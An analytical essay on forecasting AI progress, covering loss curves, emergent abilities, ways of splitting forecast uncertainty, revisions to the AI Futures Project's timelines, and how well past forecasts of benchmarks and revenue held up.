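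Part of the break could also come from the measurement. Loss is an average per token, and AI systems cut text into tokens in different ways. If a new scheme cuts the same code into 10% fewer tokens, the same skill at prediction gives a loss 11% higher. OpenAI changed its scheme between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a worry that the graph does not correct for this. If it doesn't, the flat years could look flatter than they were, but the change can't explain a steep fall that began almost two years later. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the whole shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI concedes that the sample is small. The sample is also all code, so a developer could lower this loss by training on more code, without a comparable gain on other text.

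Anthropic published its own loss curve twelve days after OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the break is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This is roughly what gw's explanation would predict. The two companies measured loss on different data, so their loss values can't be compared directly. METR also estimated OpenAI's speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines.

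### Abilities that appear all at once

A forecaster who knew next year's loss exactly would still need to know what an AI system with that loss can do, and researchers have disagreed about this since 2022. That year Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks, including arithmetic, on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well, even though the loss curve was smooth. They called these abilities "emergent", which they defined as impossible to predict by extending the results of smaller models.

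In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the jumps in AI abilities came from the way answers were scored. For example, an examiner might give credit for a ten-token answer only if all ten tokens are right.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's score can rise smoothly under a scoring rule that gives partial credit, but stay near zero and then shoot up under one that doesn't. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, the jumps largely disappeared.

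Later work has not fully supported the claim that abilities seem to appear suddenly only because of how tasks are scored. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared language models by pretraining loss instead of size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a particular value and then began to rise, whatever the model's size and even with smooth scoring. Forecasters might therefore be able to express an ability's threshold as a loss, but Du's method finds a threshold only after some language model has crossed it.

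The argument about scoring also helps forecasters less than it seems to. People who want a sum done or a program written want the whole answer, so they care about the right-hand column. To predict that column from the smooth one, a forecaster needs to know how many steps the task takes and how reliable the AI is at each of them, and nobody has measured either for most tasks that matter.

### What loss leaves out

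GPT-4o and o3, which OpenAI released eleven months apart, have roughly the same pretraining loss. Lorica gives their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index as 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A table from Epoch AI lists o3 about two points lower, which barely changes the comparison. The best score on the index rose from 150 in August 2025 to about 158.5 the following March, or roughly 15 points a year. The 22-point gap between the two models therefore equals about a year and a half of industry-wide progress at that rate.

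The same thing happened over longer periods. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best index score sped up by 90% in April 2024, midway through the years when OpenAI's loss hardly changed. This supports nostalgebraist's view that reinforcement learning caused OpenAI's speed-up. Kaplan's account of Anthropic also gives that view some support. Techkoll reports him saying that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains on measures like the index but almost no change in loss.

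In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. OpenAI's loss fell much faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own version of it, the METR Capability Index, shows a break at that point. The choice of scale is unlikely to explain this. The points on such an index are defined by a statistical model, and nobody knows how many points a given fall in loss should be worth. But converting one smooth scale into another would hide a sudden sevenfold change in slope only if the conversion happened to flatten at exactly the loss where the change occurs.

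On 5 December three METR researchers proposed a different explanation, in a note that METR says has had less review than its reports. They think AI systems differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to work through a problem at length before answering. Better use of tokens raises test scores even when the underlying language model has barely improved, and both indices let AI systems use output tokens freely. According to the note, the share of OpenAI's progress that comes from better prediction rather than better use of tokens has changed over time.

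This fits GPT-4o and o3 well, but it fits 2026 only with the extra assumption that gains from using tokens slowed at about the time that gains from pretraining sped up. That could be a coincidence, or it could happen because a laboratory moves chips and researchers to whatever brings the best return, so that one source of progress slows as another speeds up and the total looks steady. Someone could check by scoring OpenAI's systems on questions they must answer immediately, without intermediate work. If the METR researchers are right, those scores should show a break in early 2026.

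### Riemann, twenty-eight years early

In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium class in about 2054. The Millennium problems are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. gw also mentions in passing an OpenAI system that solved "NS", presumably the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven.

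A respondent who gave 2054 as a median may still have allowed some chance of 2026. But other open problems in mathematics were also being resolved unusually quickly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together. The most resolved in any one of those years was four. At the average pace of those 34 years, fewer than one would have been resolved in six months.

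djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a machine might stumble on by searching through many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So AI was mostly proving things, as people do. The count doesn't show how long this can last. At the same pace the other 68 problems would be gone in about 13 months, but AI may simply have taken the easier third.

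Forecasters had some warning. In November 2024 Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems that mathematicians had written for it, and the best AI systems solved fewer than 2% of them. A month later OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25%, and scores kept rising. Why did so few people conclude that AI would solve famous open problems next?

One reason lies in how tests measure ability. In the kind of statistical model that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, an AI system of ability $a$ solves a problem of difficulty $b$ with probability

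$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

Results on FrontierMath give a good estimate of an AI's ability $a$ relative to problems that its authors had already solved. To predict a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a forecaster also needs the hypothesis's difficulty $b$. She knows only that everyone who has tried to prove it since 1859 has failed, which sets a minimum for $b$ but no maximum. A forecaster who believes $b$ is extremely large could therefore see FrontierMath scores rise without changing her mind.

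The test also measured something different from what mathematicians need. FrontierMath's problems have definite answers, usually numbers, so that a computer can mark them, and an AI system can sometimes reach the right number without a proof. An open problem, by contrast, may need an idea that appears in no textbook. It was therefore reasonable to think that the test overstated AI's mathematical ability.

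Open problems are easier than test questions in one way, because one success is enough. Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance of proving some theorem each time it tries. On a test of 300 such problems, with one attempt each, it would most likely score zero. If it tried a single theorem 5,000 times, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one proof would be over 99%. The true figure would be lower, since a system that lacks a key idea will lack it every time. Still, proof checkers can now easily pick out a correct argument from thousands of wrong ones. The bottleneck view predicts that AI will do well at this sort of work, because a computer can check the answers. Forecasters could have guessed from this that AI would succeed at mathematics early, but they had no way to predict the year.

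### From abilities to useful work

Raschka says that pretraining supplies an AI system's knowledge, later training gives access to it, and the surrounding software, which provides tools and memory, lets the system apply it. Someone has to build that software and fit it to a particular job, and the result can lag far behind the benchmarks, as Naam's comparison with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures showed.

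Simple arithmetic makes some of this predictable. If a job consists of many similar steps and one failure ruins it, an AI system that fails at one step in a hundred has an even chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps. A system that fails at one step in two hundred has an even chance of finishing one of about 138. If the failure rate keeps halving at regular intervals, the time horizon therefore doubles at the same intervals.

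An AI might do each of a job's hundred ordinary steps with 99.9% reliability but succeed only 30% of the time at one awkward step, such as working out what the client really wants. It would then complete the whole job 27% of the time, and perfecting every ordinary step would raise that only to 30%. A forecaster with excellent data on ordinary steps would be right about every job with no awkward step and badly wrong about the rest. She usually can't tell in advance which jobs have an awkward step, because the people who do them rarely write those steps down.

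### Ignorance that research could remove

Somebody could find out much of what forecasters don't know about loss and abilities. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's graph plotted against training computation instead of dates, which would show whether OpenAI used far more computing power in 2026 or got far more out of each operation. Patel and Han ask whether synthetic data (text that AI systems write for training other AI systems) can make up for a shortage of human writing. They didn't test this, and pretraining could stall if it can't. Davidson asks AI companies to publish how they measure algorithmic progress, because the meaning of the figures depends on the size of the test runs.

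Linking loss to abilities will be harder. When OpenAI's data came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Before each large run, laboratories could forecast the loss and list the tests they expect the finished system to pass and fail, then publish the list alongside the results. After a dozen runs it would be clear whether anyone can make these predictions. If nobody can, forecasters will know to put little weight on loss curves when predicting abilities.

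No research programme of this kind would have helped with events that nobody had listed. The 2024 survey asked about a Millennium problem, so its respondents knew what might happen but had no good way to date it. The forecasts of 2020 are a better example of missing an unlisted event. Some users of GPT-3, released that year, soon noticed that it did better on problems when it wrote out the intermediate steps. Researchers documented the effect properly in 2022, and in 2024 laboratories built a new generation of AI systems around it. Those systems account for much of the rise in the index while OpenAI's loss stayed flat. Cotra's 2020 model had a parameter for algorithmic progress, and a higher setting could have captured some of this, but the model did not distinguish an AI system that answers at once from one that works on a problem for hours.

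Pachocki thinks a burst of new training methods is possible in 2027. Forecasters can debate how likely that is, but nobody can yet list the abilities such methods would bring.

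## How can a forecaster tell which kind of uncertainty is at work?

When a forecaster says that a milestone will come "between 2028 and 2045", the range alone doesn't show why she is uncertain. She may be unsure about one doubling time, be torn between two models, or have no model she trusts. If she can write down the models she takes seriously and how strongly she believes each, simple arithmetic separates uncertainty about parameters from uncertainty about which model is right. That arithmetic doesn't capture ignorance of mechanisms, so she has to look for it in other ways.

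### Splitting the spread

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out a forecast is. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in years. Suppose the forecaster has two models of the same milestone. Model A has a mean date of 2030 and a standard deviation of 2 years. Model B has a mean of 2042 and a standard deviation of 5 years. She weights A at 60% and B at 40%.

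The law of total variance holds that her overall variance is the average variance inside the models plus the variance of the models' means:

$$\operatorname{Var}(T) = E[\operatorname{Var}(T \mid M)] + \operatorname{Var}(E[T \mid M])$$

$T$ is the date, $M$ is the model, and $E$ is an average weighted by her beliefs. The variance within the models is $0.6 \times 2^2 + 0.4 \times 5^2 = 12.4$. Her overall mean is 2034.8, so A's mean is 4.8 years earlier and B's is 7.2 years later. The variance between the models is $0.6 \times 4.8^2 + 0.4 \times 7.2^2$, or about 34.6. The total variance is about 47, so the standard deviation is 6.9 years. About 74% of the variance comes from the difference between the models' means.

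That percentage helps identify which research is worth doing. If she learned every parameter of both models exactly, but not which model was right, her standard deviation would fall only from 6.9 years to 5.9. If she learned which model was right, it would fall to either 2 or 5 years, depending on the model.

The 74% depends on her beliefs as much as on AI. If she gave A a weight of 99%, the share from disagreement would fall to 25%, and if she believed only A, it would be zero and her standard deviation would be 2 years. An overconfident forecaster will therefore attribute very little of her uncertainty to disagreement between the models. If neither model describes the real process, neither term accounts for that.

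Variance is also an awkward measure for dates, because a few very late runs can dominate it. The range of dates can be wide: Eli Lifland's 80% interval for automated coding once ran from 2027 to 2085. If some runs never reach the milestone, the variance can't be calculated. A forecaster can avoid these problems by splitting her uncertainty about a quantity on a fixed date, such as the logarithm of the time horizon in 2030.

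### The precedent in climate science

In 2009 the climate scientists Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton split the variance in temperature projections for the 21st century into natural variability in the climate, differences between climate models, and differences between scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. They used projections from 15 models run under three scenarios and calculated the split for each decade. For the global average temperature, natural variability matters mainly in the first decade or so. Differences between models then make up the largest share for several decades, but differences between scenarios are the largest source by the end of the century.

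AI forecasts should show a similar shift as they extend further ahead, because an error in the pace of progress grows every year and an error in the starting time horizon doesn't. Better measurement of today's AI would mostly help with next year's forecast.

The method doesn't transfer cleanly to AI, though. Each climate model ran with one set of parameters, so what Hawkins and Sutton called model uncertainty combines each model's sensitivity to its parameters with disagreement between models. The 15 models also came from research groups that share ideas and sometimes code, so the spread between them may be too narrow. This problem is worse for AI, which has few models, and two of the best known, Thomas Kwa's and the AI Futures Model, use the same equation for software progress. Climate models also all rest on physics that nobody in the field disputes, which gives some reason to think the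 real climate lies somewhere near them, but AI forecasters have no equivalent theory.

Sarma and colleagues want influential models of AI progress to undergo adversarial testing, as climate models do. The testing would include published sensitivity analyses and regular comparisons of predictions with outcomes, done by institutions independent of the organisations whose futures the models predict.

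### People are not models

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a survey of experts by the Forecasting Research Institute, splits the variation in AI forecasts into two parts. Across all its questions, the uncertainty within each expert's own forecast and the disagreement between experts each made up roughly half of the total.

This half-and-half split is by person, so it doesn't show how much of the variation comes from parameters and how much from rival models. Suppose a panel of 100 experts knows only models A and B. If 60 of them believe A completely and 40 believe B completely, 74% of the variation lies between people. If all 100 give A 60% and B 40%, the models and overall weights are the same, but none of the variation lies between people because every expert has the same wide forecast. To find the split by model, a survey would have to ask each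 expert for several dates, each under a stated assumption, such as that time horizons keep doubling at a steady pace.

### 2027 and 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project published very different dates in 2026. The institute's dates appeared in June, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The AI Futures Project published its dates in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic.

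| Who | Milestone | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, June | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, June | the same | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI can do all the research of a leading AI laboratory | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

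Comparing 2050 with 2027 would be a mistake, because the superhuman AI researcher needs to be good only at AI research. The last row is a fairer comparison, and its gap of about 22 years is more striking because that row's milestone is the stricter one.

The two forecasts also rest on different assumptions. The institute's dates assume that the milestone arrives this century. The median superforecaster gave that an 80% chance, and the median expert gave it a similar one. Dropping that assumption moves the experts' median from 2050 to about 2057, based on interpolation between that median and their upper quartile of 2065. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

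The 22-year gap between the experts and the AI Futures Project accounts for at most 40% of the total uncertainty, if each group gets half the weight and the experts' forecast is bell-shaped. The experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier, which implies a standard deviation of about 19 years. Even if the AI Futures Project had no uncertainty about its date, the variance within the groups would be about 186, compared with 121 between them. Most of the spread is therefore inside the typical expert's own forecast, and the published figures don't show whether that expert is unsure about parameters or unsure which model is right.

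The institute also asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. An AI that can do all of a laboratory's research in 2027 must also be able to do these tasks, so about three years of the gap already exist at this milestone. The experts expect the broad milestone to take another 20 years. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would go from eight hours to a work-year in 32 months. The experts must expect the doublings to slow down a great deal, or think that long software tasks are not the main obstacle to automating other professions. Most of the gap therefore looks like disagreement between models.

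### What moved the date last time?

A forecaster's revisions are also evidence of which kind of uncertainty is at work, if she records why she made each one. When the AI Futures Project replaced its 2025 model that December, it pushed back its forecast for full coding automation by three to five years. The project reported that modelling improvements had changed its views more than new evidence had.

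The April 2026 revision was of the opposite kind. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 with the model's equations unchanged. The AI Futures Project explained that he had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and reduced the 80% time horizon needed for automated coding from three years to one. Reducing the required horizon removes about 1.6 doublings. Under steady growth, that accounts for six to nine months of the shift of roughly a year and a half, so most of the rest probably came from the faster doubling.

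In August the project changed the structure again, and the dates hardly moved. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described two serious weaknesses in their use of time horizons. It was unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about whether the doublings get easier. They added two other ways of setting the finish line, one that extends the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and one that uses AI companies' revenue. A forecast that survives a change of method deserves somewhat more trust, and the project said it felt somewhat more confident, but three months later it had to revise the forecast sharply.

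Some revisions fit none of the three kinds of uncertainty. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledges that the project's original model had "a few outright errors". A coding mistake can look like a structural difference until somebody reads the code. A forecast can also shift because the question has changed. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median goes from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November. But the earlier figure is a guess based on his 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, while the later one is his date for a "point of no return", which might come well before or after human-level AI.

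### Using surprise as a test

The split of the variance comes entirely from the forecaster's own beliefs, but events can test those beliefs. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that METR's estimates implied a 1.7-fold speed-up.

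After a surprise, a forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update her belief in rival models. She multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. In an invented example, she gives a slow model 80% and a fast model 20%, and the event had a 4% chance under the slow model and a 30% chance under the fast one. The products are 0.032 and 0.060, which rescale to about 35% and 65%, so this one observation leads her to favor the fast model.

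If both models had given the event a 4% chance, the products would be 0.032 and 0.008, and the weights would still be 80% and 20%. She would learn nothing about which model is better, but the event's low probability under both would be a sign that both may be wrong. Bayes' rule would not show this by itself, since it only redistributes belief among the models on her list.

She can add an entry called "none of these". Suppose she gives it 5% and scales the other two down to 76% and 19%. If she thinks an unknown process would have produced the event 10% of the time, the new entry rises to 12%. If she thinks it would have done so 50% of the time, the entry rises to 40%. Nobody can calculate how often an unspecified model would produce the event, so the probability she ends up giving to "none of these" is mostly a guess.

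A similar case actually occurred in mathematics. In Murphy and colleagues' survey, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, which is 4% a year if spread evenly over 15 years. In November 2026, about a year after the survey appeared, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The experts disagreed widely about AI in general, but few of them can have expected this so soon.

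A single surprise can mislead, because events with a 4% chance do happen. Anyone who publishes 25 such forecasts should expect about one of those events to occur. This is a weak excuse if the AI Futures Model is wrong about the speed of AI research, because that is what it was built to predict.

The more serious problem is that METR published an *estimate* of the speed-up, which may be wrong. Suppose the report had an 80% chance of appearing if the speed-up were real, and a 20% chance if it were not. The slow model gives the report a probability of $0.04 \times 0.8 + 0.96 \times 0.2$, or 22%, and the fast model gives it 38%. The forecaster's weights move only from 80/20 to 70/30. Much of the argument in November was in effect about what those 80% and 20% chances should be. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), relays the AI Futures Project's observation that a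 public graph supports the claim that scores now rise about 1.9 times as fast as before. Much less public evidence, it says, supports the claim that AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, which gives the 1.7 figure.

People who had expected such a report should also change their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks many forecasters were belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He agrees that timelines should get shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

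Evidence can also bear on only part of a model. Tadepalli points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, whereas people with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything. They expect that step to be slow because data from other fields is hard to collect. Models that disagree about the speed of this step can give METR's finding the same probability, and then Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. The 22-year gap between the experts and the AI Futures Project comes partly from disagreement about this step.

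### Two surprises in opposite directions

Several surprises together can show where a model is wrong. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* story, a figure they later raised to 75%. But in November, AI's contribution to the pace of research appeared to be about five months ahead of the story, which has a 1.7-fold speed-up around April 2027.

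One wrong setting for the overall pace can't explain both results, because slowing the story down would bring it in line with the measurements but make the speed-up even more surprising. The error is more likely in the link between how capable AI is and how much it helps researchers. Lifland and colleagues reach a similar view by another route, inferring that each recent point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has multiplied AI's help with software research by a larger factor than earlier points did. Alternatively, Anthropic's unreleased systems may be well ahead of the public ones that the grading covered, or the 1.7 may be too high.

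### What the AI Futures Project did next

Lifland and colleagues first kept only the model's simulated runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which put the median date for the superhuman AI researcher in February 2027. This approach treats the surprise as sensitivity within a model, because it assumes the equations are right and the true parameters lie in an unlikely part of their ranges.

Filtering produces a date even from bad equations, as long as a few runs happen to match, so it helps to check what else the surviving runs imply. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste already equalled that of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's November tests, in which its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although designing evaluations is only one kind of research judgement. The forecast also moved later when the project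 required runs to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, so many of the runs that matched November were evidently growing too steeply to match May.

Lifland and colleagues also tried simpler methods, which treat the problem as disagreement between models.

| What the method extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The recent rate of AI progress, until AI's research taste is good enough | July or September 2027 |
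| AI's help with research per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

With the filtered model, the dates span about 16 months, a narrow range for AI forecasting. But the methods are less independent than they look. The one based on research taste is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and most of them depend on measurements or reports from Anthropic. If those figures are too high, most of the dates are too early. According to the project, the staff reports may be too optimistic. But three of the four methods leave out the further speed-up that automation should bring, which would make their dates too late.

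Finally, the authors tried to find out why their model had failed. They considered different parameter values and equations, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. Searching the equations for errors is a response to possible ignorance of mechanisms, and that ignorance remains for now. The new dates should therefore have wide intervals in both directions. The remaining uncertainty is not a reason to return to the August dates, which came from the model that failed.

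The final forecast, that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, is a judgement based on all this and other evidence. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of the forecasters, had given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

### Why the borders move

The forecaster with models A and B could combine them into a single larger model with a switch that selects A's equations 60% of the time and B's the rest. The switch is a parameter of the new model. The total variance is still 47, but all of it now lies within one model, even though neither AI nor her beliefs about it have changed.

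AI forecasters often turn a dispute between models into a dispute about the value of a parameter. They once fitted different curves for steady and shrinking doubling times, but the AI Futures Model covers both with a single parameter, the difficulty growth factor. Similarly, the scaling and bottleneck views of experiments differ in the value of $\rho$ in the substitution formula. Reducing a dispute to a parameter is usually an improvement, because people can then argue about the evidence for particular values and consider the values in between.

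But this can hide the dispute. A modeller who lets $\rho$ vary between −0.5 and 0 has excluded the view that it is −2, and her sensitivity analysis will not reveal the omission. Kwa's ranges have similar hard limits. A forecaster who wants to know whether a model covers her opponent's view can check whether some of its runs produce the future her opponent predicts.

Uncertainty about a parameter can also become uncertainty about which model to use. The AI Futures Project's difficulty growth factor was formally a parameter, but people disagreed about it so strongly, and with such large effects, that in August the project looked for methods that didn't need it. A parameter can also behave like a choice between models when it has a threshold. Self-improvement in the AI Futures Model speeds up on one side of $b = 1$ and fades on the other, so averaging over both sides gives a result that describes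 neither case.

The labels are most useful when they guide what a forecaster does next. If more data of the same sort would narrow the range of a parameter, she can treat the uncertainty as sensitivity within a model, even if it began as a dispute between two camps. If people who have seen all the same data still choose values at opposite ends of the range, she should treat it as disagreement between models and look for an observation that would distinguish between the two ends. She can't turn ignorance of mechanisms into a parameter by widening the model, because somebody must first think of the mechanism.

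## How accurate have AI forecasts been, and on which questions?

In recent years, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on tests and how much money AI companies would earn. Famous predictions about jobs and politics have more often put events too early.

### Test scores beat the forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about threats to humanity. They also forecast AI results on several tests, including when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that participants had given to this and three other results.

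| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' a 1 in 500 chance. But the results are related, since a better language model tends to score higher on every test. Someone who underestimated the general pace of progress in 2022 would have been wrong about all four, so the errors in the table are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

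The participants greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Across the 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the rule either.

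The institute's later surveys had similar results. In late 2025 it asked its expert panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected AI to solve 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast. However, a reader pointed out in a comment that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, about three more than the median expert expected by the end of 2026.

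In spring 2026, the median expert on the panel expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the Forecasting Research Institute was still collecting answers, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The 421 people who answered a survey by the newsletter AI Digest did much better. Around the start of 2025, the survey asked them to forecast where several measures would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

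| Measure | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

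These respondents followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench. Some had disregarded the trend in its scores because they thought the test was hard. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, since a system that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

### Why was Benjamin Todd too slow?

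In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares forecasts by superforecasters, experts, company leaders and himself with what happened over 18 months. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took between six and 18.

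Todd joined the institute's panel in August 2025. He forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He did better on time horizons, where his forecast of six hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 seems on track. Three of his formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

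He gives two reasons. One is that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old pace and the new one, and then the new one continued. Forecasting the middle is a sensible way to limit the size of an error when either pace might hold, but it almost guarantees some error, because the true pace is likely to be close to one of the two.

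His other reason is that he had misread percentages. On a benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. In the kind of statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, steady growth in ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor every month.

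On FrontierMath, the best AI systems' score rose from about 2% in November 2024 to 40% at the end of 2025. The odds of a correct answer rose from 0.02 to 0.67, or five doublings in 13 months. At the same pace, the odds would double another three and a half times over the next nine months, giving a score of 88%. A straight line through the same two scores gives only 66%. The actual score was 94%, so the earlier pace of doubling, without any acceleration, accounts for most of the rise from 40%.

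That calculation uses two data points, and OpenAI's o3 accounted for much of the rise between them in a single month. It would have been harder in 2025, when a forecaster had to decide whether o3 was a one-off jump or part of a trend.

### Revenue and computing power

The 2025 survey's largest miss was revenue, which came to nearly double the median forecast. The questionnaire's starting figure of $4.7 billion was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the total had grown to about $6.4 billion by that December. The median respondent expected 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly half of the error in proportional terms. The other half came from growth, which was 4.8-fold. This is an example of sensitivity within a model, since the starting value and the growth rate were both too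 low.

Superforecasters also underestimated AI revenue in 2026. Todd reports that they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and that the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even the *AI 2027* scenario was too low. Its largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

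Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website, underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in measures of research publications. They also overestimated economic measures, though by less.

### Scenarios written as stories

A scenario makes dozens of claims at once, about technology and about how people respond to it. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* during a weekend workshop in 2021, as a history of the following five years. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) compares it with what happened. Kokotajlo correctly expected text predictors to become chatbots, then systems that write notes to themselves as they work, then agents. His estimate of about $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations for the largest training run of 2024 also held up.

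Kokotajlo's claims about politics and culture mostly didn't come true. He expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI that shifts people's political views, and an internet split into ideological camps, each with its own services. He has since said that he was probably wrong about persuasion. *AI 2027* has a similar weakness. In its story, China merges its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Nardo's explanation is that forecasters can predict capabilities by taking a steady trend seriously, but no such trend exists for how the public or a president will respond.

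The forecasters in the 2025 survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the actual figure was about 0.6%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the predictions in *AI 2027* with what happened. They first estimated that events were moving at 65% of the story's pace, and later put the figure at 75%. At 65%, a change that the story puts a year away takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes about 16.

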